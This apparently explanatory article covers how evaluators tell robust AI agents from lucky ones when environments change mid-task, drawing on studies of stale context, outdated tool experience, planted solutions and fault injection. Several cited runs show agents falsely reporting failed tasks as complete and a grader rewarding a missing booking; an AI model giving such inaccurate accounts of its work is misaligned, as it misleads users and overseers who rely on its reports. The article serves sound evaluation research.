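# Telling robust agents from lucky ones when the environment changes mid-task

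## What counts as a lucky success when conditions change

An AI agent is a language model, with the software around it, that works on a task by taking actions and reading their results. Developers test agents by giving them tasks and counting how many they complete. That count becomes hard to interpret when the world can change while the agent works, as when a fare goes up or a colleague edits a file the agent has already read. The agent may still finish correctly because its way of working copes with the change, or because something it didn't check happened not to matter. Both count as successes, but only the first gives much reason to expect the agent to succeed again.

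### An invented task: buying the cheapest flight

In an invented task, a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest direct flight from London to Lisbon on a certain Friday. The agent finds three fares on a booking site. Before the agent pays, the site raises the morning fare without any message. The payment form takes a flight number and shows no price.

| Flight | Fare at the search | Fare at the purchase | Fare at the purchase, harsher version |
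|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | £120 | £128 | £142 |
| Midday | £135 | £135 | £135 |
| Evening | £150 | £150 | £150 |

One agent reopens the results page before paying, compares the fares and buys the morning flight. Another buys the morning flight it noted during its search, without checking the fares again. Both pass because the morning flight, at £128, is still the cheapest.

The environment is everything the agent acts on: the site, its fares, the payment form, the user, and the rules that govern them. A run is one attempt at the task, from the request to the end. Its trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's reasoning text, actions and observations. A perturbation is a change the evaluator makes deliberately, such as the fare rise. The fare rise is also a silent change, because acting on the old fare produces no error message. A run without the fare rise is a clean run, and a run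 with it is a perturbed run.

The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the run succeeded, and its verdict can depend heavily on what it checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that can finish by saying it has booked a flight, while the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the site's database.

An agent's policy is how it chooses its next action from what it has seen so far, across all situations and not only the ones in a given run. An evaluator wants to know about the policy but sees only a small part of it in one run.

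### Three kinds of luck

In the harsher version, where the morning fare rises to £142, the agent that works from its notes overpays by £7 and fails, though the agent itself hasn't changed. Its pass at £128 was an assumption-dependent success, meaning that it depended on an unchecked condition that happened to hold, in this case that the morning flight would stay the cheapest. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines the assumptions of a particular successful trajectory as the facts about the environment that its success depends on and that the instruction never mentions. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case, in which agents new to a calendar tool with vague documentation passed every time if the tool numbered January as month 1, and 40% of the time if it numbered January as month 0.

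Repeating the same test does not expose a lucky success, because an agent that always buys from its notes will pass the £128 version every time. The evaluator has to change the environment so that the agent's assumption no longer holds.

Language models also vary from run to run, which produces a different sort of luck. Suppose an agent rereads the fares in about three runs out of ten and otherwise relies on its notes. It then passes the £142 version about three times in ten. An evaluator who ran it once and saw a pass has seen a chance success, which the same agent would often not repeat under the same conditions. Repeated runs can show how often the agent checks the fares, though how many are enough is a statistical question. They can only show this if the change makes an agent that relies on its old notes fail. At £128 the erratic agent passes every time, like the others, whether or not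 it rereads the fares.

The remaining possibility, a grader-dependent success, is that something went wrong and the grader missed it. *Demystifying evals* points to the obvious version, in which the grader accepts the agent's closing message as true, but subtler ones occur in practice. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) documents an airline-support run, "The Phantom Booking", in which the simulated user was not entitled to cancel or change a ticket. The user then agreed to a new booking, but the agent never made it. The run still got full reward because the grader checked only the old reservation, which the agent had left alone. The agent was not entirely to blame, because the simulated user's message agreeing to the booking also contained the marker that ended the conversation.

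An evaluator can catch a missing booking by inspecting the trajectory and the final state of the environment, but has to intervene when that record is ambiguous. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) examines one such problem, in which an agent that comes across the answer to a test question while searching gets the same mark as an agent that worked it out. Luo and Peng planted a source containing the correct answer and, in a matched condition, replaced it with a wrong answer of the same type. Across three open-weight models, success was 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer, so part of the score depended on what the planted source contained.

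*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses "lucky" more loosely, for coding runs that pass by a disorderly route. Such runs made up 10.7% of 1,136 passes. A disorderly route may be a warning sign, but it does not establish that the agent would fail on another attempt.

### Why one correct run cannot identify the policy

An evaluator who knows only that an agent bought the morning flight cannot say much about why. The purchase fits a policy of rereading fares and a policy of trusting notes. It even fits a policy of always taking the morning flight. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, borrow the term "equifinality" from the behavioural sciences for different routes to one endpoint, and they make the problem precise. Let *M*(π) be the score of a policy π on some test, and let φ(π) be a property the evaluator cares about, such as robustness. If there are two policies with

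*M*(π_A) = *M*(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B),

then *M* does not identify φ. The evaluator needs a further measurement, taken from the trajectories, that differs whenever φ differs.

The two agents in the flight task are easy to tell apart by counting their visits to the results page between the search and the payment. But reading trajectories can't always separate a lucky agent from a robust one. An agent might reopen the results page out of habit and then buy the flight in its notes whatever the page shows. At £128, its actions and observations would be identical to those of an agent that rereads the page carefully. The two agents differ in what they would do at £142, which no run at £128 tests.

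There is a general result behind this. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) considers every possible way *U* of scoring a trajectory between 0 and 1, and writes *J_U*(π) for the average score of policy π in one fixed environment. The largest gap that any such scoring can produce between two policies is

sup_U |*J_U*(π) − *J_U*(π′)| = TV(*P*^π, *P*^π′),

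where *P*^π is the probability distribution over trajectories under π. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of trajectories. When both policies produce the same distribution, the right-hand side is zero. No success check or safety statistic computed from the trajectories can then separate the policies in that environment, and more runs do not help. A difference in the reasoning text would count as a difference in trajectory, but an agent need not write down what it would have done at another price. So the evaluator has to change the environment.

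Robotics shows that real systems with nearly equal scores can differ greatly when conditions change. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. In 6 of the 10 tasks in one standard test suite, the object to pick up is in the same place in all 50 starting states. Two models, X-VLA and π0.5, succeeded on 97.8% and 98.2% of the standard starts, with both set to execute ten actions between observations. The researchers then shifted the object by 4 to 12 cm, keeping only placements where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time, as evidence that the task was still possible there. X-VLA succeeded on 22.1% of these and π0.5 on 89.5%. In one task, X-VLA succeeded on every tested start before the object was shifted by 8 cm and failed on every one afterward.

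Machine-learning researchers had met the same problem in ordinary prediction. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to train several models that perform alike on familiar data and differently on unfamiliar data. It adds that even good performance on unfamiliar data "might happen by accident" and depend on hidden assumptions. An agent can therefore also succeed by luck after a perturbation, as the agent with the stale notes did when the fare rose to £128.

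### Changes before a run and changes during it

In the robot experiment, the researchers moved the object before the run began. Many studies of changing conditions work this way, and they are easy to mistake for tests of the flight problem. When the change comes before the run, everything the agent observes is true, but an expectation it brought with it is false. A mid-run change can make a correct observation false after the agent has made it.

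Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a definition that fits the flight task well. Let *o_i* be what the agent saw when it read a source *R* at step *i*. The observation is stale at a later step *j* if it is still in the agent's context, the text from which the model works, and

*o_i* ≠ read_*j*(*R*),

meaning that a fresh reading would return something else. By this definition the £120 in the agent's notes is stale at £128 just as it is at £142. Only at £142 does the stale value lead to the wrong purchase.

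Their example has the same structure. An agent reads in a shop's configuration file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent wrongly answers that an order of 60 does not qualify. If the question had been about an order of 120, the agent would have answered correctly using the same outdated threshold.

Liu and colleagues also built 40 question-answering tasks in which a file changes right after the agent has read it. Claude Sonnet 5 answered all 40 correctly when nothing changed and 20 when the file changed. The count alone is not enough to call those 20 successes robust, because the model may have reread the file in some runs, and in others the outdated sentence may not have affected the answer.

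Singh and colleagues alter a software environment before the agent starts, for instance by making a directory read-only when an earlier successful run had written to it. The agent discovers the obstacle while working, so from the outside the run looks as if something changed partway through. The test is hard enough that GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% on one of their task sets. It measures whether an agent can give up a wrong expectation when the evidence arrives. But an agent could do well on it without ever doubting anything it had already read, and that habit leads to failure in the flight task.

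Other studies change the environment between tasks. *EvoArena* (2026) presents successive versions of an environment, and *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) changes the environment partway through a stream of tasks, each of which starts with a fresh conversation. *Experience Rot* is a borderline case. Its tool changes between one task and the next, but in the main experiment both tasks are in the same conversation, so the agent's context still contains stale observations.

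For a true mid-run change, the agent must see the old value before the update. If the update comes too early, the agent reads the new value and has nothing outdated to act on. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) has the application show the old value first and change the record only at a later request. In its clinic-booking task, the location of a session changes this way. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 runs when the confirmation step showed nothing extra and in 15 of 16 when it showed the current location, so the model was able to make the booking once it had the right information.

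Kadu and colleagues write that evaluations commonly treat an application's state as fixed once a run begins. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, observe that in most agent benchmarks the environment changes only when the agent acts. Their benchmark, a simulated smartphone, adds events timed independently of the agent's actions. The agent may still be warned about a change, as in one sample task where the user tells it in advance to update the calendar if a friend proposes another time. Aryan, Liu and Childress (2025), in *AbideGym*, make the same complaint about reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. They propose a grid-world game in which a key stops opening a door if the agent stands still too long.

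### The Atari games and the memorised list of actions

Reinforcement-learning researchers had already dealt with one extreme case of luck. The Arcade Learning Environment, a test suite of dozens of Atari 2600 games, was fully deterministic for years. Each game started in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence and replaying it without reacting to the screen.

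Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe the Brute, a program some of them had built to exploit this. It stores the histories of actions and screens it has encountered and follows the best one so far, with an occasional random action to look for something better. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

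Their remedy was "sticky actions", where at every time step the environment has a 0.25 probability of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. A player who watches the screen can correct for this a moment later, but a fixed list of actions soon stops matching what is happening in the game. When the researchers repeated their experiment with sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN, a neural network that chooses actions from recent screens, went from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. The Brute had scored about twice as much as DQN on the deterministic versions, so that test ranked the two in the wrong order for anyone who wanted an agent that reacts to the game. The Brute had as much practice with sticky actions as without them, so surprise alone does not explain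 its lower scores.

The Brute is a simpler case than most that evaluators of language-model agents will meet. Everyone knew which assumption it relied on, and a single kind of noise was enough to break that assumption. A booking agent may rely on dozens of unwritten assumptions.

Machado and colleagues also considered randomising only the start of each game, either by adding a random number of idle steps or by starting from a position taken from human play. They decided against it because the game is still deterministic after the start, and methods like the Brute still perform well.

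## How agents fail to recover from a change

An agent recovers from a change if it still reaches the original goal, or if it correctly reports that the goal is out of reach. In the flight task, where the morning fare rises to £142, recovery takes five steps. The agent first has to encounter the change by reopening the results page, because the site doesn't announce the new fare. It then has to notice that £142 differs from the £120 in its notes. Next, it has to diagnose the cause, because a fare rise requires a new comparison, while a page that failed to load only requires another try. It then has to revise its plan and buy the midday flight. Finally, it has to verify the result, for instance by opening the finished booking and comparing its price with the other fares.

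A run can fail at any of these links, though a later link sometimes makes up for an earlier one. An agent that bought from its notes might still recover if it notices the mistake when it opens the booking and the airline allows cancellations. The links also overlap. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of agents on long tasks into seven categories and lets one run belong to several. Its example of an undetected change is an agent that keeps writing database queries with the old column names after someone has renamed the columns. Some of those queries fail with an error that the agent can notice, but others run normally and return wrong results.

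### Agents that stop looking

Xu and colleagues, whose calendar tool with shifting month numbers appeared earlier, give the most detailed account of the first two links. In one of their runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash schedules a meeting with Frank and Paul by putting their names in a field called "attendees", and the calendar stores the event correctly. The calendar then switches to a version in which the field is called "guests". The user next asks for an event with Grace and Erin, and the model receives the request along with a tool definition, a description of the tool's inputs, that now lists "guests". The agent writes "attendees" anyway. The calendar accepts the call but ignores the unrecognised field and stores an event with no participants, and the agent tells the user that the event is scheduled. The same model, given the same request and definition but no earlier task, uses "guests" and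 succeeds.

Real services do behave like this. In a test of production services that Xu and colleagues cite, four out of five ignored an undeclared field without returning an error. In the to-do app Todoist, priority 1 is the highest priority in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

The full experiment used three small services (a calendar, a task list and a mail client), each in two versions that differed in one detail. An episode had an earlier task and a final task of the same kind, such as scheduling two different events. In the valid-experience arm, both tasks ran on the same version. In the outdated-experience arm, the service silently changed version between them. A third arm had only the final task. The agent carried out the earlier task itself, and an attempt counted only if the service stored what the user had asked for, so the experience was correct when the agent gained it.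 The researchers ran every change in both directions so that a difference in difficulty between the versions would not skew the comparison.

Six models went through 12,624 episodes. The researchers excluded 136, nearly all because the agent failed all ten attempts at the earlier task. In every arm, the agent could search the current documentation and call a tool that showed what the service had actually stored.

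| Where the agent could learn the current usage | Success, no experience | Success, valid experience | Success, outdated experience | Searched the documentation before writing, no experience | Searched before writing, outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% | 25% | 6% |
| Only in the documentation (a field or value) | 100% | 100% | 26% | 100% | 1% |
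| Only in the documentation (the meaning of a number) | 88% | 100% | 42% | 70% | 0% |
| Nowhere in writing | 63% | 100% | 23% | 35% | 1% |

The last row covers incomplete documentation. For example, the documentation might give priority as a whole number from 1 to 4 without saying which end is highest. The user explained this in the earlier task but not in the final one. Agents without experience relied on a default assumption, which was sometimes right. They succeeded every time when the calendar measured an event's length in minutes, but only 17% of the time when it used seconds. Much of their 63% success rate was therefore assumption-dependent. Valid experience raised the rate to 100%, while outdated experience lowered it to 23%, 40 percentage points worse than never having used the tool.

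That 23% is also an average over agents with very different success rates. Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 93% of these runs and GLM-5.3-Flash in 40%, while the other four models each succeeded in at most 2%.

When the documentation was complete, one search would have prevented most of the failures. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before writing anything, but only 1% of agents with outdated experience did. When the change was a new field name or a new structure, agents had got through 135 of the 144 earlier tasks without opening the documentation, so the old documentation had not misled them in those runs. In 61% of those runs, the first write of the final task still repeated the old usage, because one successful call was enough for agents to keep using it.

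The agents' reasoning shows no sign that they could tell valid experience from outdated experience. They referred to the earlier task in 24% of runs when their experience was valid and 25% when it was outdated. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field for the duration in minutes, but it reasoned that "The tool accepted duration_minutes before" and used the field again. The run failed because the agent did not revise its plan after noticing the change.

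Success after a change fell as agents gained experience, from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten, when the documentation was complete and the old calls were still in the conversation. Moving the experience out of the conversation helped somewhat. On final tasks that needed information from the earlier one, Xu and colleagues found that success was 53 percentage points lower with outdated experience than with valid experience when the earlier task was in the conversation. The gap was 27 points when the agent had only a memory file it had written for itself, and 30 when it had saved a reusable script along with a note. Agents working from notes searched the documentation more often, but 60% to 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value as a fact.

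These are small synthetic services with one change each, and every model ran in the same bare software loop. A commercial agent with its own checking step might do better.

### Seeing something without taking it in

An agent can also come across relevant information and ignore it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by leaving a complete solution to the task where the agent would find it. They recorded whether the agent came across the solution and whether it then opened or ran it.

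On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. Three models found it in 79% to 81% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, where agents run errands through simulated apps, the solution was a command listed in the help text. In 97.5% of runs, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b read that the command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it called the command in only 0.5%. On a set of programming tasks, a more explicit file name did not make agents more likely to interact with the file. They interacted with SOLUTION.sh in 8.4% of runs and with SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0%.

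Nothing changes during these tasks, so they do not measure recovery. They are useful for testing whether the agent notices the information, because it is certain to encounter it.

There is little evidence that the agents left the planted answers alone because they thought using them would be wrong. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what the agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting. It found no run in which an agent suspected a trap, and agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of runs in any condition. In AppWorld, GLM-4.7 did not mention the solution in 99.6% of the runs where it saw the command and didn't use it. An agent might have reasons that it doesn't write down, but more reasoning made gpt-oss-120b use the solution more, which would be odd if the model were avoiding it on principle.

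*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces a mid-task change. In one episode, the agent plays a production supervisor who chooses among four interventions for each work order, from leaving the queue alone to rerouting the work. The agent sees eight measurements per order, and a hidden rule based on three of them determines which intervention gives the highest reward. It makes 96 decisions in 12 batches. Before each batch, it may invent its own cases and see the reward each intervention would have produced.

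The rule changes without notice after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. A new measurement replaces one of the three, and another of them starts to count in the opposite direction. The agent can detect the change by repeating an old query or by seeing its earnings fall. It can't simply compare new cases with old ones, because the researchers remove finished cases from its context.

The researchers ask the agent which measurements matter and in which direction, once just before the change and again at the end. They keep these answers out of its context too, so that the question doesn't reveal the change. Across eight models, the agent gave the same answers both times in 36.3% of episodes. The share was lowest for Gemini 3.8 Flash (12.1%) and highest for GPT-6 Luna (65.6%), with GPT-6 Sol at 21.9%.

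Giving the same answer before and after the change does not prove that an agent missed it. If the agent had identified only the one measurement whose role stayed the same, it would have had nothing to correct. This possibility matters because only 23.8% of the assessments before the change named exactly the right three measurements.

The agents' decisions are firmer evidence. Wang, Lai and colleagues score them on a scale where random choices earn 0 and perfect ones earn 100. The six models that performed clearly above chance lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. By the last two batches they had recovered some of the loss, but each was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level.

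### Getting the cause wrong

An agent that notices something is wrong may still not know how to respond. In *STT-Arena*, Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 227 tasks in which the environment changes while the agent works, and compared failed runs with successful ones to see where they diverged.

Each task contains a trigger, a piece of code with a condition and an effect. The condition depends on the state of the environment and on the simulated time and place. As soon as it holds, the effect alters the environment or removes a tool. In one blueprint, the agent has to ship insulin to a clinic. If the agent looks up the clinic's opening hours when a vehicle is already on the road, the trigger moves the closing time from 17:00 to 12:00 and the delivery deadline from 17:00 to 10:00. The agent then has to cancel the first delivery and send another vehicle by a direct route.

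Read literally, that blueprint may never produce the change, because the expected plan checks the opening hours before the vehicle leaves, and an agent that doesn't check again won't set off the trigger. Hui and colleagues screen for such problems by having one agent write a plan on the assumption that nothing will change and a second agent carry it out. They keep the task only if the trigger fires on schedule and the plan then fails. This also removes changes that don't matter, such as the fare rise to £128.

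Thirty of the 227 tasks become impossible after the change, and the agent passes these if it recognises that and tells the user. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 35.39% of all tasks, averaged over three runs. It passed 41.8% of the easy tasks, 23.7% of the hard ones and 52.2% of the impossible ones. The models tested were the leading ones in spring 2026, so these success rates are already dated.

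The comparison with static versions of the tasks should stay useful for longer. Hui and colleagues removed the triggers, restored the original success criteria and ran four models again. All four did better, and their ranking changed substantially, so an evaluator who had picked a model on the static tasks could have picked the wrong one. Some of the drop in performance with triggers is probably due to task length rather than failure to notice or diagnose the change, because a disruption adds steps and gives agents more chances to go wrong.

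The researchers name three recurring failures. The first is continuing to act on outdated information about the environment. In the case they trace, the agent has to start irrigating a field at 07:00. It looks up the irrigation schedule under a guessed name and learns that no such schedule exists. It tries more than twenty other names, then starts assigning and closing valves without rechecking the state of the field or considering that it might have to create a schedule.

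Hui and colleagues call this "stale-state execution", but the term doesn't quite fit this case. The agent had never seen a schedule, so it was relying on an expectation rather than an outdated observation. It encountered evidence against that expectation more than twenty times and never took it into account.

In their example of misdiagnosis, an agent is booking a trip from Shanghai to Paris with a stop in Amsterdam when a new transit rule takes effect. The booking tool rejects the passenger as ineligible for the routing. The agent assumes this is a formatting problem and resubmits the booking with the passenger number and flight number written differently. When that fails, it checks that the flight is available, concludes that the rejection was a glitch and tries again. It finally switches the stop to Frankfurt, where the same rule applies. A stop in Istanbul or Doha would have avoided the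 rule. The agent encountered the change, noticed a problem and revised its plan, but it still failed because it had misidentified the cause. Wang, Bai and colleagues illustrate the same error with an agent that mistakes "file not found" messages for temporary glitches when a cloud-sync program has moved the folders.

In both examples, the agent never looks for evidence that would separate one cause from another. A case from Wang, Lai and colleagues is more troubling because the agent did look for such evidence. In a production episode, the change reversed the effect of a line's throughput trend, so that rising throughput favoured a stronger intervention instead of a milder one. After the change, GPT-6 Sol queried two invented cases that differed only in this trend. When the trend went from −1 to +1, the payoff from resequencing the work fell from 0.67 to 0.51, and the payoff from overtime,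 a stronger intervention, rose from −0.08 to 0.12.

The new direction is clear from those numbers, but at the end of the episode the agent still reported the old one, even though it had correctly identified that another measurement had been replaced. Across all eight models, agents identified the replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and identified the reversal but missed the replacement in 4.1%. They seem to be better at recognizing that a different measurement now matters than that a familiar one now has the opposite effect.

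### Stopping at the first sign of success

In the third failure in *STT-Arena*, the agent does nearly everything right but mistakes the success of one tool call for the success of the task. It has to deliver 500 doses of vaccine to a clinic by 15:00. A breakdown at the northern warehouse puts the doses there in quarantine and cancels the vehicle. The agent notices, finds 320 doses at the eastern warehouse and sends them. The dispatch tool reports success, and the agent declares the task complete. The clinic is still 180 doses short, and a third warehouse that the agent never queried has 200.

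Failing to read back what the service stored also explains most of the failures with outdated experience. Xu and colleagues looked at 350 runs in which the tool definition showed the change. In 184 of them, the agent used the old field or value and did not read back the stored result, and 183 of those runs failed. In another 97, the agent made the same mistake but then read back the result, and 94 of those succeeded.

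Qwen3.8-Flash did well because it read back every write. Even with the current definition in front of it, it used the old field or value in 88% of its first writes, a rate in the same range as the other models'. It still ended up succeeding in every run, while MiniMax-M3, which never read anything back, succeeded in 5%. An evaluator couldn't tell from the final scores alone that Qwen3.8-Flash was no better than the other models at noticing that a tool had changed before using it. It would presumably be much less robust with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

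Agents that skip the check also can't warn the user that the task failed. With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience ended with a message reporting the task as done. With incomplete documentation, 405 of 438 did, and the agent told the user that the request had not taken effect in only 12. The researchers identified these messages by keywords, so the counts could be slightly off, but not enough to matter. A correct report of failure would have counted as recovery only if the goal had been unreachable, and it was reachable. Such a report would still have been far more useful to the user than a false report of success.

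### Ability or habit

An agent may fail to recover because it lacks a necessary ability or because it doesn't habitually use an ability it has. Evaluators can distinguish these causes by prompting the agent to take the missing step and checking whether its success rate rises. Xu and colleagues did this most systematically, using conversations that always contained outdated experience.

| What the researchers added | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
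|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| A version number and a notice that the service had been updated | 50% | not tested |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation before writing | 29% | not tested |
| The same instruction in the user's final message | 99% | 25% |
| The current documentation itself in the user's final message | 99% | not tested |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% |
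| A service that returns the stored object after every write | 79% | not tested |

When the documentation was complete, the agents clearly failed out of habit. Once the instruction to read the documentation was placed next to the request, every agent searched and nearly every run succeeded, so the agents were able to use the new interface. Similarly, in the clinic-booking task described earlier, Claude Opus 5 nearly always succeeded once it saw the current location.

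Telling the agents that the service had changed had almost no effect, even though the notice referred them to the documentation. An instruction that worked in the user's message backfired when it was placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. Agents followed it there in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones. They may have skipped looking again because they had already looked once. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash wrote, "I already know the format from the previous search".

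When the documentation is incomplete, the agent can't look up the new meaning and has to find it by trying a value and looking at the result. Telling agents to read the documentation left success at 25%. They succeeded in 69% of runs when told to try a value and check the result, but needed an average of 10.6 calls to the model, compared with 3.1 when their experience was valid. Success rates again varied widely, from 96% for Qwen3.8-Flash to 21% for Muse-Glimmer-30B. All the agents received the same reminder, so differences in ability probably explain much of that variation.

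The last row of the table is harder to classify. When every write returned the stored object, the agent could see the stored state without a separate check. Success rose to 79%, but in 59 of the 77 remaining failures the agent received an object that plainly showed the wrong state and did nothing about it. This looks like the cases where agents saw planted solutions and ignored them.

Engländer and colleagues also inserted a message when gpt-oss-120b first came across the planted file, asking it to reflect on whether anything it had seen could be relevant. Its use of the file rose from 37% to 53% of runs. When they put the content of the solution in the task itself, the success rate rose from 55.9% to 76.3%. They conclude that the model can use such information but habitually doesn't. More reasoning also helped, raising use of the file from 18% of the runs in which the model saw it at the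 lowest reasoning setting to 46% at the highest.

Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of additional training, including one that removed files partway through a task and restored them later to imitate a changing environment. None of them made agents use what they found more often. The researchers hypothesize that training runs mostly show an expert whose tool results match the plan. A model that learns from such runs would get practice in fetching what it expects but little in handling unexpected results.

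The production-supervisor experiments are the best evidence that habit does not fully explain the failures. Wang, Lai and colleagues required agents to query a minimum number of invented cases before every batch. GPT-6 Luna's queries rose from 23 to 68 per episode, and its score fell from 35.1 to 32.3. GPT-6 Sol's queries rose from 99 to 120, and its score fell from 61.9 to 54.0. When the researchers instead left the finished cases in the context, Luna's score rose to 51.5 and Sol's to 66.6. The agents could therefore learn from evidence they were given, but making more queries did not help them, which suggests that they chose uninformative cases to query. The researchers did not measure the quality of the queries directly. *AdaExploreBench* is also more demanding than the other tests, because the agent has to work out a rule with several parts instead of reading one line of documentation.

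*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, suggests a deeper cause. It argues that current agents explore by varying how they sample from a fixed distribution, and that they do not keep a model of their environment that they test and improve. On that view, a reminder prompts one immediate check but leaves the agent no more inclined to doubt what it knows. The behaviour under the system-prompt instruction is consistent with this, but also with simpler explanations.

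Agents fail to look and to check mostly out of habit, but their failures to work out what has changed are at least partly due to limited ability. An evaluator who reminds an agent to check the documentation learns what it can do when someone suspects a change. In ordinary use nobody knows when to give that reminder, so the score without it is the one that predicts how the agent will behave.

Reminding the agent to read the documentation every time is possible but uses more computation. When nothing had changed and the agents would have succeeded anyway, the reminder raised the number of model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 and the input text by 40%. Relying on experience is sensible in a stable environment, but agents have to give up some of that efficiency to be safe when the environment can change.

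### Histories that researchers write for the agent

Researchers who study agent memory often give the agent a history they wrote instead of letting it do the earlier task itself. This is convenient and ensures that every agent has seen the same thing. Xu and colleagues tested whether it gives the same results as letting the agent do the task.

The researchers wrote a history of an earlier task in which the agent makes the correct call for the old version, reads back the stored result and confirms it. Agents given this history succeeded in 88% of final tasks after the change, compared with 46% when they had done the earlier task themselves. They copied the checking step along with the outdated call, reading back their first write in 84% of runs, compared with 30% after their own earlier task. When the researchers deleted the checking step from the written history, agents read back their first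 write in only 17% of runs and succeeded in 58% of final tasks.

Outdated experience appeared to lower the success rate by 11 percentage points when measured with the tidy history, but it lowered the rate by 54 points when measured with the agents' own experience. A test of mid-run changes could easily underestimate the harm in the same way. An evaluator who scripts the first half of a run, to make sure the agent has seen the old value before it changes, will be tempted to script careful behavior. The real agent may then continue to be more careful than it would have been on its own.

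## Choosing a change that tests the agent's assumptions

Many of the changes an evaluator could make would not reveal these failures. In the flight task, raising the evening fare from £150 to £160 makes no difference because the agent already had no reason to buy that flight. Raising the morning fare to £142 matters, but the agent hardly has to adapt if the payment form displays the new price beside a list of cheaper flights. If the site stops selling tickets altogether, careful and careless agents both fail.

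Misses of the first kind are common enough to distort results. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program on that connection that delayed, corrupted or withheld some of the tools' replies. In 55 of the 450 runs with this program, the agent never encountered a fault. In at least 17 of those, it called no tools and just wrote a plausible answer. The average score for completing the task was 60% lower than without faults across all 450 runs, and 67% lower when the 55 runs are left out.

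Easy workarounds have a similar effect. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) edited the tool lists that agents receive. Removing a tool lowered the success rate of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, by 5.3 percentage points, and listing a nonexistent tool lowered it by 4.3. Rewriting a tool's description, for instance by falsely limiting the tool to certain file types, lowered it by 21.1 points. Each group had only about 20 edits, on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. False descriptions probably did more harm because they produce no error, whereas an agent can see that a tool is missing and use another.

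An impossible task is also a bad test, because every agent fails it. It lowers the average score without distinguishing between agents, unless the grader gives credit for reporting that the goal can't be reached, as Hui and colleagues' grader does.

### Fixed lists and changes derived from successful runs

Most researchers write a list of changes in advance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses seven types of tool failure with preset frequencies, from timeouts (30% of injected faults) to empty replies (2%). *ReliabilityBench* (2026) sets the chance that a tool call fails, from 5–10% at the lightest level to 25–30% at the heaviest. Xu, Han and colleagues alter four things an agent reads: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, and the tool descriptions. They alter each in three ways, by leaving something out, adding something irrelevant,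 or making something wrong. Ten models lost an average of 21.8% of the score they got without these changes on one set of tasks, and 26.4% on another.

Evaluators can apply the same list of faults to every agent, and they can match it to the problems that tools actually cause. Iannillo and colleagues took their mix of faults from problem reports in 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools, and 71.2% of it is plain error messages. A list like this is better for estimating how an agent copes with common faults.

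Choosing changes from a list is a poor way to find out whether the agent can give up something it relied on, because the listed changes aren't tied to the agent's strategy. In *AgentPerturb*, a separate model checked that each edit altered one thing, kept the goal, left a way to succeed and could run, but not that the old solution had stopped working. Some of the perturbed runs may therefore have been effectively the same as clean runs.

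In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) keep a fixed list but tie it more closely to what the agent does. Where several tools can do the same job, they apply the fault to whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by a lucky choice. They also calculate the recovery rate only over runs in which the agent encountered the fault.

The alternative is to start from a success and ask what it depended on. Alvaro and colleagues did this for software in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015). They traced a correct outcome back through the data and messages that produced it to find the faults that could have prevented it. *From Failures to Supervision* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that plan physical tasks. It builds each disturbance from the current scene and the agent's recent actions, for instance by undoing the agent's correct placement of an object.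 Every disturbance must be relevant to the task, physically plausible and recoverable.

### How AGNI builds a changed task

Singh and colleagues automated this approach in September 2026 for tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. Their pipeline, Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection (AGNI), uses GPT-5.5 for every step that needs a language model. Each task comes with an instruction, a software environment, a grading script and a reference solution (a script known to work).

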